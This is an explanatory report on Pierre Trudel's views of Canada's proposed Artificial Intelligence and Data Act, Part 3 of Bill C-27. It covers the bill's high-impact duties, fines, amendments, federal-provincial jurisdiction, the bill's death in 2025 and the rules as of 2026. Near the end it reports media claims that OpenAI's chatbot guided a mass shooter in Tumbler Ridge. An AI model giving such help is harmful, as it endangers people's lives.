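# Pierre Trudel's views on Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Bill C-27)

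## What was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and who is Pierre Trudel?

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA; in French, *Loi sur l'intelligence artificielle et les données*, or LIAD) was a proposed Canadian federal law on the development and use of artificial intelligence in the private sector. The government introduced it in June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27, which also contained two proposed privacy laws. Parliament never passed it. AIDA placed its main duties on the companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems and left much of the detail to regulations that the government would write later.

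Pierre Trudel is a Quebec law professor who works on the law of information and digital technology. The Royal Society of Canada, which elected him in 2017, lists him as a full professor at the Public Law Research Center of the Université de Montréal and describes him as a pioneer in the law on producing and circulating information in analog media and on digital networks. According to an undated biography from CAN-TECH Law, an association of technology lawyers, his research covers privacy, broadcasting, journalistic standards, connected devices and methods for drafting rules of conduct in networked environments. He also writes a column for general readers in *Le Devoir*, a French-language daily in Montreal. Most of those readers are in Quebec, which has its own statutes on privacy and information technology.

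### Trudel's texts on the bill

No text in which Trudel discusses AIDA by name has surfaced, but the list of his writings checked for this report is incomplete. It includes none of his *Le Devoir* columns, where he would most likely have commented on a federal bill, so the lack of a known text is weak evidence that he never discussed AIDA.

The list does include one text on the regulation of digital technology that covers AI, dated 28 November 2023. Quebec's Ministry of Justice commissioned it that March from Trudel and two other law professors, Vincent Gautrais and Nicolas Vermeys. *LCCJTI+* (Gautrais, Trudel and Vermeys, 2023) surveys trends in technology law around the world and proposes ways to update Quebec's 2001 statute on the legal framework for information technology. It concerns provincial law, and its opening pages do not mention Bill C-27.

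In their report, Trudel and his two colleagues describe AI as one of several growing risks. They write that algorithms can replace human decisions without people always knowing how a decision was made, and that deep learning makes this opacity worse. They think it important to ask whether automated decisions need rules beyond those in the 2001 statute and in Law 25, Quebec's 2021 privacy reform. This discussion shows what Trudel was willing to sign jointly, but it is not a verdict on AIDA, and the text does not identify who wrote each passage.

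### Whom AIDA covered

Bill C-27 brought back most of an earlier privacy bill, C-11, and added AIDA. The government had tabled C-11 in November 2020, but it died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. On 16 June 2022, the day C-27 was tabled, the federal industry department, Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, issued a press release promising clear rules on both personal information and the responsible development of AI. *Nouvelle législation visant à renforcer la protection de la vie privée* (2022) presents both as a matter of public confidence in the digital economy.

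*Projet de loi C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a summary that the Library of Parliament prepared for members in July 2022, gives the fullest neutral account of the original text. AIDA had 41 sections. Most regulated AI systems in the private sector, three created general criminal offences, and the last dealt with the law's entry into force.

The regulatory part applied to two kinds of "regulated activities" in international or interprovincial trade and commerce. The first was processing data about human activity, or making it available, in order to design, develop or use an AI system. The second was designing or developing an AI system, making it available, or managing its operation.

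AIDA largely excluded government. It did not apply to federal institutions, so a federal department that used AI to sort benefit claims would have had no duties under it. It also excluded products, services and activities under the authority of the Minister of National Defence, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the Communications Security Establishment (the federal signals-intelligence agency). The government could extend that exclusion by regulation to other federal or provincial bodies. Because the exclusion covered products and services, it could also cover a private contractor's system.

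The bill defined "harm" as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. Damage to a group or to public institutions did not count unless it also harmed particular people in one of these ways.

### The duties on a high-impact system

Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applicants and sells it to employers across Canada. Under AIDA it would have gone through the following steps.

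1. Assess whether the software is a high-impact system, using criteria set by regulation. The company had to keep a record of its reasons, including when it concluded that the software was not high-impact.
2. If it is high-impact, set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or of biased output.
3. Monitor those measures, checking both that people follow them and that they work.
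4. Publish a plain-language description on a public website. It had to cover the system's intended use, the content, predictions, recommendations or decisions it is meant to produce, and the mitigation measures in place.
5. Notify the minister as soon as possible if use of the system causes material harm or is likely to.

The publication duty also applied to whoever managed the system's operation, so an employer running the software might have had to post its own description of how it actually used the system.

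The bill defined "biased output" as output that disadvantages someone, directly or indirectly and without justification, on a ground of discrimination prohibited by the Canadian Human Rights Act. An example would be a ranking that marked women down for no job-related reason. The definition excluded output whose purpose and effect were to reduce a group's disadvantage.

The Act also required anyone who processed anonymised data or made it available in a regulated activity to establish measures for how the data was anonymised and how it was then used or managed. This duty applied whether or not a high-impact system was involved.

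The company carried out most of these steps itself, and none of them required a licence or a government inspection before the software went on sale. The company even made the first decision, whether its software was high-impact, though it would bear the costs if the answer was yes. The minister could exercise outside control later.

### The minister and the proposed commissioner

The minister in charge of AIDA could order a company to hand over the records it had to keep. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had broken one of its duties, the minister could also order it to carry out an audit at its own expense or to hire an independent auditor, and then to act on the audit report. The minister's strongest power was to order a company to stop using a high-impact system or making it available, which required reasonable grounds to believe that the system created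 a serious risk of imminent harm. The minister could make an order enforceable as a Federal Court order by filing it with that court.

Under AIDA, the minister could require a company to publish details of its compliance, though not confidential business information, and could publish details of a company's breaches. If the minister had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken another law, or was likely to, the minister could share confidential material with bodies such as the federal privacy commissioner, the Canadian Human Rights Commission and their provincial counterparts. The recipient had to agree in writing to keep it confidential.

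AIDA also allowed, but did not require, the minister to designate an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner. The commissioner would have held only the powers the minister delegated, which could include any power under the regulatory part except the power to make regulations. In the privacy half of Bill C-27, by contrast, the existing privacy commissioner received powers directly from the law, and a new tribunal would have heard appeals from the commissioner's decisions. According to Charland and colleagues, that tribunal could hear only privacy cases, so a company could not have appealed an AIDA order to it.

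### Offences and fines

It was an offence to break any of the duties described above, to obstruct the minister or an independent auditor, or to give them false or misleading information. A prosecutor could prove the offence against a company by showing that one of its employees or agents had committed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken all due care to prevent the offence.

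The three general offences dealt with worse conduct:

- possessing personal information in order to build or use an AI system, while knowing or believing that it came from a crime;
- making a system available while knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm or considerable property damage, or being reckless about it, where the harm then occurs;
- making a system available with intent to defraud the public and cause considerable economic loss to an individual, where the loss then occurs.

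The maximum penalties depended on the offence, the offender and whether prosecutors proceeded by indictment, the more serious procedure in Canadian criminal law, or by summary conviction, the simpler one.

| Offence | Procedure | Organisation | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of duties, obstruction, false information | Indictment | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater | Fine set by the court |
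| Breach of duties, obstruction, false information | Summary conviction | $5 million or 2%, whichever is greater | $50,000 |
| General offences | Indictment | $25 million or 5%, whichever is greater | Fine set by the court, prison for up to five years less a day, or both |
| General offences | Summary conviction | $20 million or 4%, whichever is greater | $100,000, prison for up to two years less a day, or both |

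For large companies, the percentages matter more than the dollar amounts. In the first row, 3% of annual revenue exceeds $10 million once revenue passes about $333 million, and a company with $10 billion in revenue would have faced a maximum of $300 million.

AIDA also allowed the government to impose administrative penalties without a criminal trial. Their purpose was to encourage compliance rather than to punish, and the authorities could not both impose a penalty and prosecute for the same act. The bill left the amounts and the list of qualifying breaches to be set by regulation.

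### From tabling to committee

Second reading is a Canadian bill's first substantial debate, when members of the House of Commons argue over its general purpose and vote on whether to continue. Bill C-27 came up for second reading on 4 November 2022, almost five months after it was tabled. Hemmadi (2022) reported in *Champagne calls for Parliament to move forward with privacy legislation* that the bill's sponsor, Innovation Minister François-Philippe Champagne, told reporters that day that Canada's privacy laws were 20 years old. The bill passed second reading on 24 April 2023, according to The Hill Times, an Ottawa political newspaper.

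The House referred the bill to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on the same day. At this stage, committee members hear witnesses, then go through the bill clause by clause and can rewrite it in detail. Champagne appeared before the committee on 26 September 2023, and the committee was still studying C-27 when it met on 2 November (House of Commons, *Témoignages*, 2023). On 28 November, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) wrote to the committee about the government's planned amendments. Trudel's joint report for Quebec has the same date, so it is unlikely to have taken the letter into account.

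According to a timeline by the law firm Gowling WLG, the privacy commissioners of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia testified on 12 December 2023, and the clause-by-clause review started in April 2024. After that review, the bill still needed a report to the House, a third reading, the same stages in the Senate, and royal assent. It got no further, and openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) gives its last status as "in committee".

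### A law and its regulations

The text before the committee contained only some of the rules companies would have had to follow. In Canada, a statute and the regulations made under it are both binding law. Parliament passes the statute after debate and votes in both houses. The statute can authorise the cabinet (formally the "Governor in Council") or a single minister to make regulations on particular subjects. These regulations take effect without a vote in either house. The government usually publishes a draft of them in its official journal, the *Canada Gazette*, and invites comments before it settles the final version.

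Regulations cannot go beyond the power that the statute grants, and a court can strike down one that does. Parliament can also amend the statute to take that power back. Within those limits, the government can change a regulation much faster than Parliament can change a law, which is convenient for technical matters. But members vote on the statute before seeing the rules that will fill in its details.

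A regulation under AIDA binds everyone it describes, whereas a ministerial order, such as an order to stop using a system, binds only the company that receives it. The minister could also issue guidelines to help companies comply, but these are not binding.

Under AIDA, the cabinet would have decided, among other things, which criteria made a system high-impact, what counted as "material harm" for the duty to notify the minister, and how administrative penalties would work. The minister's own regulations would have covered more procedural matters, including the records companies had to keep and the form of their public descriptions. A company reading the bill in June 2022 could therefore learn the maximum fine for failing to mitigate the risks of a high-impact system, but not whether its own system counted as high-impact. After royal assent, AIDA would have come into force on dates set by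 cabinet order, and the duties on high-impact systems could not have applied to anyone until the cabinet had also written the criteria.

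## What did Trudel say about high-impact systems and rules left for later?

Trudel's known criticism of AIDA is one sentence in a 2023 study for Quebec's Ministry of Justice, written with Gautrais and another co-author. In a survey of how Europe, Canada and the United States regulate digital technology, they call Bill C-27 "nébuleux" (nebulous) and say that many of its provisions, notably those on AI, are imprecise and will be clarified by a later regulation. They refer to the part of the bill on AI without naming AIDA.

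In the same sentence, the three authors give the bill some credit for following a worldwide trend toward denser rules. From about 1990 to 2010, they say, governments mostly left the young Internet industry alone so that it could grow. Since then, laws have multiplied and become more demanding, above all in Europe. They think Canada has adapted its laws little and still lacks major statutes that specify and expand companies' duties. So they seem to criticize C-27 as vague because they want more binding law, not because they think AI needs no new statute.

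Right after the complaint, they note without comment that Champagne recommended a voluntary code of conduct in September 2023. At that point, Canadian companies were free to ignore the code, and the bill did not contain its own main criteria.

There is no known statement by Trudel on the definition of "high-impact system". But the complaint about later regulations applies to that definition more than to anything else in the June 2022 text, the version the three authors cite, because AIDA's main duties depended on the definition.

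### What the maker of a hiring tool could know

In the summer of 2022, lawyers for the company that sells software for ranking job applicants can only guess whether the software is high-impact. A faulty ranking can cause both economic loss and discrimination, which suggests that it is. But the cabinet might choose criteria based on how many people a system affects, how serious the effects are, or how much a human controls the result. A tool that only produces a shortlist for a recruiter to read could be high-impact under some of these criteria but not others.

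If the company wrongly guessed that its software was high-impact, it would have paid for compliance work that was mostly unnecessary. It might reasonably wait for the regulations before spending anything, and until then the bill would have no effect on how it designs the product.

Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, gives the most detailed account of how the government tried to fix this. In *L'intelligence artificielle (IA)*, a talk given at Trudel's university, Castets-Renard (2024) calls the original bill "un peu vide" (a little empty). The government published a companion document in March 2023. In a letter of 3 October, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) told the Commons industry committee that the government was ready to work with members on amendments to clarify AIDA. In the letter of 28 November, the minister recalled comments from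 stakeholders since the bill's tabling and from opposition members at second reading.

The main change was a list of classes of high-impact system. In Castets-Renard's summary, the classes covered AI used in:

- employment and recruitment;
- the provision of public or private services;
- biometric identification and the assessment of behaviour;
- the moderation of online content;
- health care, but only for deciding which patients to treat first, not in medical devices;
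- decisions in criminal matters;
- decisions by a court or administrative body.

Recruitment is on the list, which answers the hiring company's first question. The company can prepare for the duties on high-impact systems without waiting for a cabinet regulation. A program that only puts CVs into a common format is also used in recruitment, but whether it counts as high-impact would depend on the exact wording.

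Another amendment might have removed some hiring tools from the law entirely. The 2022 definition of an AI system listed techniques, and according to Castets-Renard it covered expert systems, older software that she does not regard as AI. The amended definition required a system to infer from data how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. A hiring tool that learns from past decisions which applicants to favour fits that definition. A tool that adds two points for each year of experience because a programmer wrote that rule probably does not, even if the rule disadvantages women who took time off to raise children.

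The amendments also dealt with general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT. A list of uses cannot classify these well, because the same model can rank job applicants, summarise a contract or write a poem. A company that builds a hiring product on another firm's model may not know what data the model was trained on or what biases resulted. The government therefore proposed duties for the developers of such models too. Gowling WLG sorts the amendments into five groups, and another of these relates to the same problem. It sets clearer obligations along the value chain, meaning the companies that build, supply and run a system.

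Even then, the bill left much to future regulations. A witness told the Commons ethics committee in late 2025 that its latest version contained some 70 references to them in 20 pages. That count does not separate important gaps, such as which systems the law covers, from routine ones, such as the format of a record. But it suggests that the list of classes removed the largest gap and left many others. The hiring company would know that it had to reduce bias, but might still not know how large a difference between men's and women's rankings it could defend.

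It is unknown whether Trudel thought the amendments solved the problem. The joint study's passages on C-27 do not mention even the changes the minister had outlined in October.

### Regulating AI by its risks

Trudel and his co-authors do not object to the bill's basic method of basing rules on the risks that AI creates. They describe a strong trend toward this approach, which they find in C-27, the European Union's AI Act and the Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI. C-27 and the AI Act both require companies that deploy AI to identify risks and take suitable precautions. The AI Act, they add, also varies the duties with the level of risk.

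AIDA also did some of this. *Transformation de la réglementation à l'ère de l'IA* (2023), from the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, says the bill classed systems by their level of impact and set stricter conditions for high-impact ones. In practice, the main distinction was between ordinary and high-impact systems.

Castets-Renard regrets that the Act had no category above high-impact systems for uses that would be banned outright. The EU bans eight uses of AI, including social scoring and subliminal manipulation. She thinks the lack of bans in Canada's proposal gave people less protection and missed a chance to say which values justify forbidding a use. In a November 2023 brief to the industry committee, the group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada asked for four categories of risk, with basic definitions in the Act itself. The top category would include systems such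 as those able to design weapons of mass destruction. The group proposed a moratorium on these systems, which the authorities would lift case by case and only on proof of safety beyond reasonable doubt.

The joint study takes no position on whether C-27 should include a banned category. It does state that nobody can prohibit algorithms as such, because they are a basic mechanism of the connected world. That claim is about a whole technology, so a person who holds it can still want to ban social scoring.

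Their own proposals show more clearly how they would use risk. These concern online intermediaries, such as social media platforms, and would go into Quebec law, so they are not amendments to AIDA. The duties would depend on how risky a platform's activities are and how much it can do about them, with more demanding expectations for platforms aimed at children. Each platform would have to look for risks before anyone complained. The process would run as follows:

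1. The platform makes a preliminary assessment of the risks to the main groups of people its activities affect, and chooses precautions.
2. It observes what happens in practice and checks whether the first assessment was right.
3. A regulator receives the assessment and the follow-up reports, reviews the precautions and orders more if necessary.
4. The public can read the assessment and comment on it.
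5. The platform keeps the assessment up to date and revises it when its activities change significantly.

The first two steps resemble AIDA's duties to assess, mitigate and monitor. The third goes well beyond them because a regulator would review the measures routinely, not only when a minister chose to step in. The public would also get more than AIDA's plain-language description.

They warn that a platform might manage risk by arbitrarily excluding certain content or activities, and they consider it essential to prevent this. Similarly, a hiring company could refuse to rank any applicant with an unusual CV. This would make its results easier to defend but might shut out immigrants with foreign degrees.

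### Rights, risks and the rejected applicant

Some legal scholars think risk-based regulation suits AI badly. Regulators developed it for products such as drugs, which a company must show to be safe before selling them. CIFAR describes the EU's AI Act as a leading example of applying this product-safety approach to AI. Castets-Renard explains that the approach is difficult to apply because AI systems now perform cognitive tasks and can damage fundamental rights such as equality and privacy. It is harder to decide how many unfair rejections a "safe" hiring tool may make than to count cases of liver damage in a drug trial.

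Castets-Renard still defends the method, mainly because the alternative would act too late. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not apply between private parties, so a rejected applicant could not use it against a private employer. A new statute could give applicants individual rights, but they could use them only after the system was on the market and had caused harm, which money does not always repair. Rules that apply before the system is sold avoid this delay and also make companies' obligations clear.

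The joint study gives a further reason in its discussion of platforms. It cites *Beaulieu c. Facebook*, a 2022 decision of the Quebec Court of Appeal, on the need to take account of hidden, indirect and systemic discrimination that its alleged victims do not know about. An applicant whom software ranks 400th out of 500 normally receives a short rejection email. She cannot compare her ranking with anyone else's, so a right to complain does her little good. A company that has all the rankings can find a pattern of discrimination if the law requires it to look for one.

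Trudel and his colleagues connect risk assessment with fundamental rights. They write that regulating algorithmic processes means requiring those who use them to guarantee that the processes comply with the law and with fundamental rights. They want the people concerned to be able to learn the basis on which an algorithm works and the reasoning behind its decisions. They also want independent verification, because they doubt that duties to manage risk would have any effect without it.

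They acknowledge that many people consider it unrealistic to require transparency from algorithms. Modern systems can be too complicated for an explanation to mean much. So they turn to others' proposal to regulate algorithms somewhat like medicines, by testing their effects, effectiveness and unforeseen consequences. They see a possible way around the problem in this comparison, which critics of risk-based rules use as an objection. An inspector could give the hiring software thousands of made-up CVs, identical except for sex or age, and see whether the rankings change, without needing to understand how the software works inside.

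The three authors say this only works if a public authority has the staff and legal power to do it. AIDA's proposed commissioner looked weak by that standard. The 2023 amendments would have added powers, but Castets-Renard reports that the federal budget gave the commissioner $5 million for 2024–25, which she considered modest.

### What can wait for a regulation

Elsewhere in the study, Trudel and his co-authors say they want rules that can respond quickly as technology changes. They praise some of the flexible mechanisms in Quebec's 2001 statute on information technology, which allowed the government to issue decrees and regulations and created a committee to help adapt the rules. The rest of the study therefore does not support reading "nebulous" as an attack on regulations in general.

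They complain that the authorities did very little with these powers in 20 years. They do not apply the lesson to C-27, but it applies easily. A power to make regulations does not oblige anyone to make good ones or to make them soon. If a cabinet had lost interest in AI after AIDA passed, the main duties might never have taken effect.

They are also uneasy about how many layers of rules technology law now has. A statute refers to a decree, the decree refers to a technical standard, and the standard requires each company to write internal documents. In their view, nobody has really mastered this approach, partly because it is not always clear whether the standards exist or what they contain. AIDA would require the hiring company to "mitigate the risk of biased output", a regulation might refer to a standard for testing bias, and the standard might require the company to set and document its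 own threshold, so the practical content of the law would be in a document the company wrote itself.

In the study's discussion of security, the authors say that delegating to standards bodies is nearly unavoidable because of the flexibility it gives laws. But they think lawmakers undermine legitimacy when they resort too easily to soft law, rules that are not binding by themselves. Elsewhere they worry that states are losing control to industry and to technical standards that lack the legitimacy of a state. For Quebec, they propose that a public committee identify and validate suitable standards.

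This worry applies only partly to AIDA, because the ministers who make cabinet regulations answer to an elected House, unlike an outside standards body. The legitimacy argument would apply fully only if the cabinet's regulations had left the hard questions to such a body.

Trudel would probably have wanted AIDA's central definition in the statute itself, where legislators would vote on it. This is an inference, but the study's complaint about the federal text supports it. The clearest evidence is the study's proposal for a new section in Quebec's statute on the duties of platforms. The study says that this section should probably define what a platform is and deal in particular with the largest ones, which carry the greatest potential risk. This definition would determine who has the duties, as the definition of "high-impact system" did in AIDA.

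A definition in a statute has a drawback, which they discuss under the heading of technological neutrality. Laws that avoid naming a particular technology tend to last longer, but they fit the facts less well than laws written for one technology. They favour neutrality by default and accept exceptions where a technology raises special problems. A list of seven classes of AI system is about as specific as a statute gets, so it would need frequent revision.

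### The critics, the government and the case for speed

Teresa Scassa and Michael Geist, two other Canadian law professors, also criticised how much the bill left to regulations. Trudel's joint study makes the same criticism, but it doesn't show that he shared their other objections to AIDA.

The government defended its approach as flexible, and it had a decent argument. It tabled the bill in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a fixed list of uses would probably have missed general-purpose models. The House did not finish second reading until April 2023, and a cabinet with the power to add classes could have responded sooner. This justifies letting the cabinet extend a list, but it does not explain why the first version had none. AI for screening job applicants was already a familiar concern, and the European Commission had proposed classing AI systems by risk in April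 2021.

Others cared more about getting a law passed at all. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, argued that Canada should act urgently. Castets-Renard also wanted Parliament to go ahead with C-27 despite its faults, because she considers algorithmic discrimination unacceptable and thinks the need to regulate is no longer seriously disputed. On this view, an imperfect law that the committee can repair is better than waiting years for another bill.

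Trudel's position on this is harder to establish. In the study, he and his colleagues write that a democratic society will quickly have to devise a regulatory framework equal to the power of automated decision-making, which sounds close to Régis's view. But they also list fashion and an "urgence invoquée" (an urgency that people invoke) among the reasons the literature on technology law has grown so large, and that wording is more detached. They do not say whether Parliament should have passed C-27 first and filled the gaps afterwards.

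## Who should regulate AI in Canada, and what changed when the bill died?

Canada's constitution does not mention artificial intelligence. The Constitution Act, 1867 divides lawmaking power between Parliament and the provinces by subject, mainly in two lists. Parliament's list includes trade and commerce (section 91(2)) and criminal law (section 91(27)). The provincial list includes "property and civil rights", which courts read broadly enough to cover contracts, civil liability, most employment and much of privacy law. The provinces also run most of the health system.

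A hiring tool falls under both federal and provincial powers. Selling ranking software from Toronto to an employer in Montreal is interprovincial trade. But if the employer rejects an applicant because of a low ranking, Quebec's employment and human rights laws normally apply, and a suit for damages would rely on Quebec's Civil Code. (Banks, airlines and telecommunications companies are exceptions, because Ottawa regulates their workplaces.) The government tried to keep AIDA within federal powers by limiting its regulatory part to international and interprovincial trade.

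### The arguments over federal power

Benoît Pelletier, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a former Quebec minister of intergovernmental affairs, thought that Parliament could validly pass C-27's rules on AI and that the provinces could pass their own. He set out this view in September 2023 in Policy Options, the magazine of the Institute for Research on Public Policy.

Pelletier first rejected two arguments that would give Ottawa much more authority over AI. One relies on the residual power, which gives Parliament any subject the constitution does not assign to the provinces. The constitution did not list AI in 1867, so it might fall to Ottawa by default. Pelletier replied that AI is not a new subject for legislation but an aggregate of existing ones, some federal and some provincial. The hiring tool fits his description, since provinces had laws against discrimination at work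 long before employers used software to rank applicants.

The other argument is that AI is a matter of national concern. The Supreme Court accepts this only for a matter with "singleness, distinctiveness and indivisibility", and only if Ottawa shows that the provinces cannot deal with it. Pelletier thought AI would fail both tests. He is convincing on the first, because a hiring tool and a program that reads X-rays have little in common beyond technique. The second is less clear than he allowed. In 2021 the Supreme Court upheld federal minimum carbon prices as a matter of national concern, partly because one province's refusal to act could harm the others. An AI developer could settle in the province with the weakest rules and sell to the whole country. But that supports federal rules on systems that cross borders, which the trade power already covers.

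Pelletier concluded that AI has a "dual aspect", meaning that both levels of government can regulate it, at least up to a point. In his view, the federal bill aimed to regulate trade in AI systems and their data, which the trade power supports, and to prohibit conduct that could seriously harm people, which the criminal law power supports.

The trade power has limits, however. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a proposed national securities law because it would have regulated the day-to-day business of an industry that the provinces govern. AIDA's wording reduced the risk of a similar ruling by leaving out activity within a single province. David Fraser, a privacy lawyer, expected this to leave significant gaps that only the provinces could fill. He told a Commons committee (openparliament.ca) that Parliament has very little jurisdiction over a computer scientist at the University of Toronto,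 or over a small company in Nova Scotia that starts to use an AI system on a small scale.

Castets-Renard and Anne-Sophie Hulin, a law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, wrote in Policy Options that AIDA covered only private companies because of the federal powers behind it. Those powers explain why the bill could not have governed a provincial ministry, but not why it exempted federal departments, which Parliament can regulate directly. They suggested that Ottawa and the provinces start discussions because AI crosses borders. They noted that an AI bill was taking shape in Quebec, with no sign of willingness to collaborate with Ottawa.

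Pelletier went further and wrote that the two levels of government have no choice but to develop common standards together, though the law does not require them to. He quoted a 2015 Supreme Court judgment for its flexible view of federalism. In that case, Quebec wanted the federal gun registry's data on its residents and Ottawa wanted to destroy it. The Court sided with Ottawa and held that cooperative federalism did not limit Parliament's otherwise valid powers. So Parliament could have passed AIDA without any province's agreement. AIDA would have prevailed over any conflicting provincial law, but a stricter provincial rule is not usually a conflict, because a company can obey both.

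Pelletier called C-27 "very timid" on AI and thought it would leave Quebec and the other provinces all the room they needed to lead. But Jean-Denis Garon, a member of Parliament for the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, complained that Ottawa was treating AI as a strictly technical and regulatory issue when it also affects culture. In the same exchange, published on openparliament.ca, he asked whether Quebec should have more of a say.

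### What Trudel has written on the division of roles

Trudel has made no known statement on whether Ottawa or the provinces should regulate AI. The closest evidence is the November 2023 study for Quebec's justice ministry, which criticizes C-27 for being vague, not for intruding on Quebec's powers.

In that study, Gautrais and colleagues write that several provisions of Quebec's 2001 statute on information technology, including sections 40 to 45, are fully suited to current questions about AI. Under sections 44 and 45, which deal with biometrics, an employer that wants to use face recognition to confirm who is taking part in a video interview needs the applicant's express consent and must first notify the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator. These duties do not depend on a federal AI law. The lawyer Lavallée (2023), in *Les grandes oubliées de l’intelligence artificielle*,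 likewise argues that the 2001 statute applies directly to some uses of AI and that people too often forget it.

The three authors also want the law to correct the imbalances of power that digital technology creates. They observe that users often bear the risks of digital services, for instance by agreeing to Facebook's terms, although they are usually the weaker party and poorly equipped to manage those risks. This is mostly a provincial matter, because the obvious tools for addressing it, contract and consumer law, are largely provincial.

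But Trudel and his colleagues do not suggest that Quebec can manage alone. They write that technologies now spread globally and that lawmakers take inspiration from one another across borders. They also find traces of the 1990s hands-off approach in the trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico, which a province cannot renegotiate. They call for "une normativité en réseau pour un droit en réseau" (networked rules for a networked law), and their proposals include sectoral regulation that works as a network.

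This would fit well with Pelletier's shared jurisdiction. A federal competition authority, a provincial privacy regulator and a human rights commission could each examine the same hiring tool and share their findings. But a province could also build such a network from its own agencies, so the proposal does not show how much of the work Trudel would give to Ottawa.

Trudel's own later slides, *La culture numérique* (Trudel, June 2024), list more general reasons why digital technology is hard to regulate. Lawmakers lack hindsight about anything new, and some technologies, such as blockchains, disrupt the usual means of control. He then repeats the joint study's passage on layers of statutes, decrees and technical standards almost word for word, which makes it easier to treat that passage as his own view. All of these difficulties would affect a Quebec AI law as much as a federal one.

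### Law 25 and the plan for a Quebec AI law

Quebec already had a rule on automated decisions while the Commons committee was studying AIDA. Since 22 September 2023, under the changes that Law 25 made to Quebec's private-sector privacy statute, an employer that uses personal information to reject an applicant exclusively by automated processing has had to do the following:

1. Tell her that the decision was automated, at the latest when it informs her of the decision.
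2. If she asks, tell her what personal information it used, the reasons for the decision and the main factors behind it, and inform her of her right to have the information corrected.
3. Give her the chance to present her point of view to a member of staff who can review the decision.

The Commission d'accès à l'information can impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, on a company that ignores these duties.

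Law 25's rule is weak because it covers only decisions made "exclusively" by software. If a recruiter looks at the ranking for five seconds and then clicks "reject", the employer can argue that a human made the decision. AIDA would have avoided this problem because it also covered systems that make recommendations. Law 25's rule also helps an applicant only after software has rejected her. But Law 25 created a parallel rule for Quebec's public bodies, while AIDA largely excluded governments.

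The Quebec government asked the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises it, to propose options for regulating AI. The council's January 2024 report, *Prêt pour l'IA*, recommended that Quebec start work on a framework law. Catherine Régis mentioned the report's launch when she testified in Ottawa. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, she said that the federal law would certainly help but would not be enough, and that it would be one part of a broader set of initiatives.

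A framework law sets general duties and usually leaves the details to later rules, so Quebec could have ended up with the same vagueness that Trudel and his co-authors criticised in C-27. Trudel is not known to have commented on the council's proposal.

### How the bill died

On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once his party had chosen a new leader. The same day, on his advice, the Governor General prorogued Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a session, and government bills without royal assent die with it. C-27 was still in committee in the House of Commons, so it died that day.

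The bill had already been dead for 11 weeks when Parliament was dissolved on 23 March for the spring election, though some accounts blame the dissolution. It came the day before the new session was due to open and removed the easiest way to bring C-27 back. After a prorogation, the House can vote to restore a bill at the stage it had reached, which would have let the committee continue its clause-by-clause review. The government has to table a new bill and start again after an election.

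The bill's death had little immediate effect on companies, although the hiring company lost a reason to prepare for AIDA's main duties. AIDA had never been in force, and Castets-Renard and Hulin had estimated that the detailed rules would take at least two years to establish after adoption. If Parliament had passed the bill in December 2024, the main duties would probably not have applied before December 2026.

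Trudel is not known to have reacted to the bill's death or proposed a replacement. His *Le Devoir* columns from early 2025 would be the first place to look.

In a book chapter, Trudel (2025, *Big data*) argues that current privacy laws focus on the link between information and an individual, and that lawmakers did not design them to ensure responsible use of the data a whole population generates. Companies obtain each person's consent, then use the data to create value in advertising and, soon, in AI predictions of people's movements and health. On this view, a new privacy law that only strengthened consent would leave much of the problem unaddressed. AIDA probably would have too, because its definition of harm covered only individuals.

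The lawyer Antoine Guilmain told the Commons ethics committee on 26 November 2025 that Parliament should evaluate existing laws and identify their gaps before considering another bill like AIDA (ETHI, 2025). He warned that in law it is often wiser to go slowly. This advice suits the hiring tool, which human rights and privacy laws already cover in part. It is less helpful for general-purpose models, because existing Canadian law offers much less guidance on how a developer should test one before release.

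### The rules in December 2026

Canada still has no general federal law on AI. The law firm Osler's *Finding the balance* (March 2026) describes a mix of sector-specific and general laws that apply to AI. In April, Durell and Bailey (2026) wrote in *AI regulation race* that the government had indicated Canada would soon have a dedicated AI statute.

In June, the government then put forward a new AI strategy, a bill that would make social media platforms ban children under 16, and a long-awaited privacy bill (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). The strategy mainly promotes AI adoption and, according to a guide from Global Legal Post, technological sovereignty.

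The social media bill, C-34, comes closest to a federal AI law. The government tabled it on 10 June, and according to Droit-inc's *Réformes majeures aux lois fédérales régissant la protection de la vie privée* (2026), it would enact a Digital Safety Act and a separate statute for a Digital Safety Commission. Global News' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* describes the bill's measures to reduce the risk that AI chatbots communicate harmful content, and its protocols for conversations that involve suicide, self-harm or violence. Safety advocates told the broadcaster that more work was needed. C-34 is about online safety, so it does not replace AIDA's duties on hiring software.

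The privacy bill revives the other half of C-27. The Global News article *Liberals introduce privacy reform bill amid concerns over AI, data use* describes it as a long-promised update to the private-sector privacy law, with protections for children's data.

In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would take up AI safety in the fall. His statement followed media reports that OpenAI's chatbot had guided the person responsible for a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. When journalists asked whether the government would consider Criminal Code changes that the province's justice minister, Niki Sharma, had requested, he replied that its work on AI safety was independent of her proposal. Le Journal de Joliette's *Le Parlement va se pencher sur la sécurité de l'IA, dit Carney* reported that it was unclear whether he meant the existing digital safety bill or a separate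 one. There is no sign that the government had tabled a separate AI bill by early December.

Sharma wanted the changes to ensure that AI companies bear responsibility. She had to ask Ottawa because only Parliament can make criminal law under the division of powers, though her province can change its own rules on civil liability.

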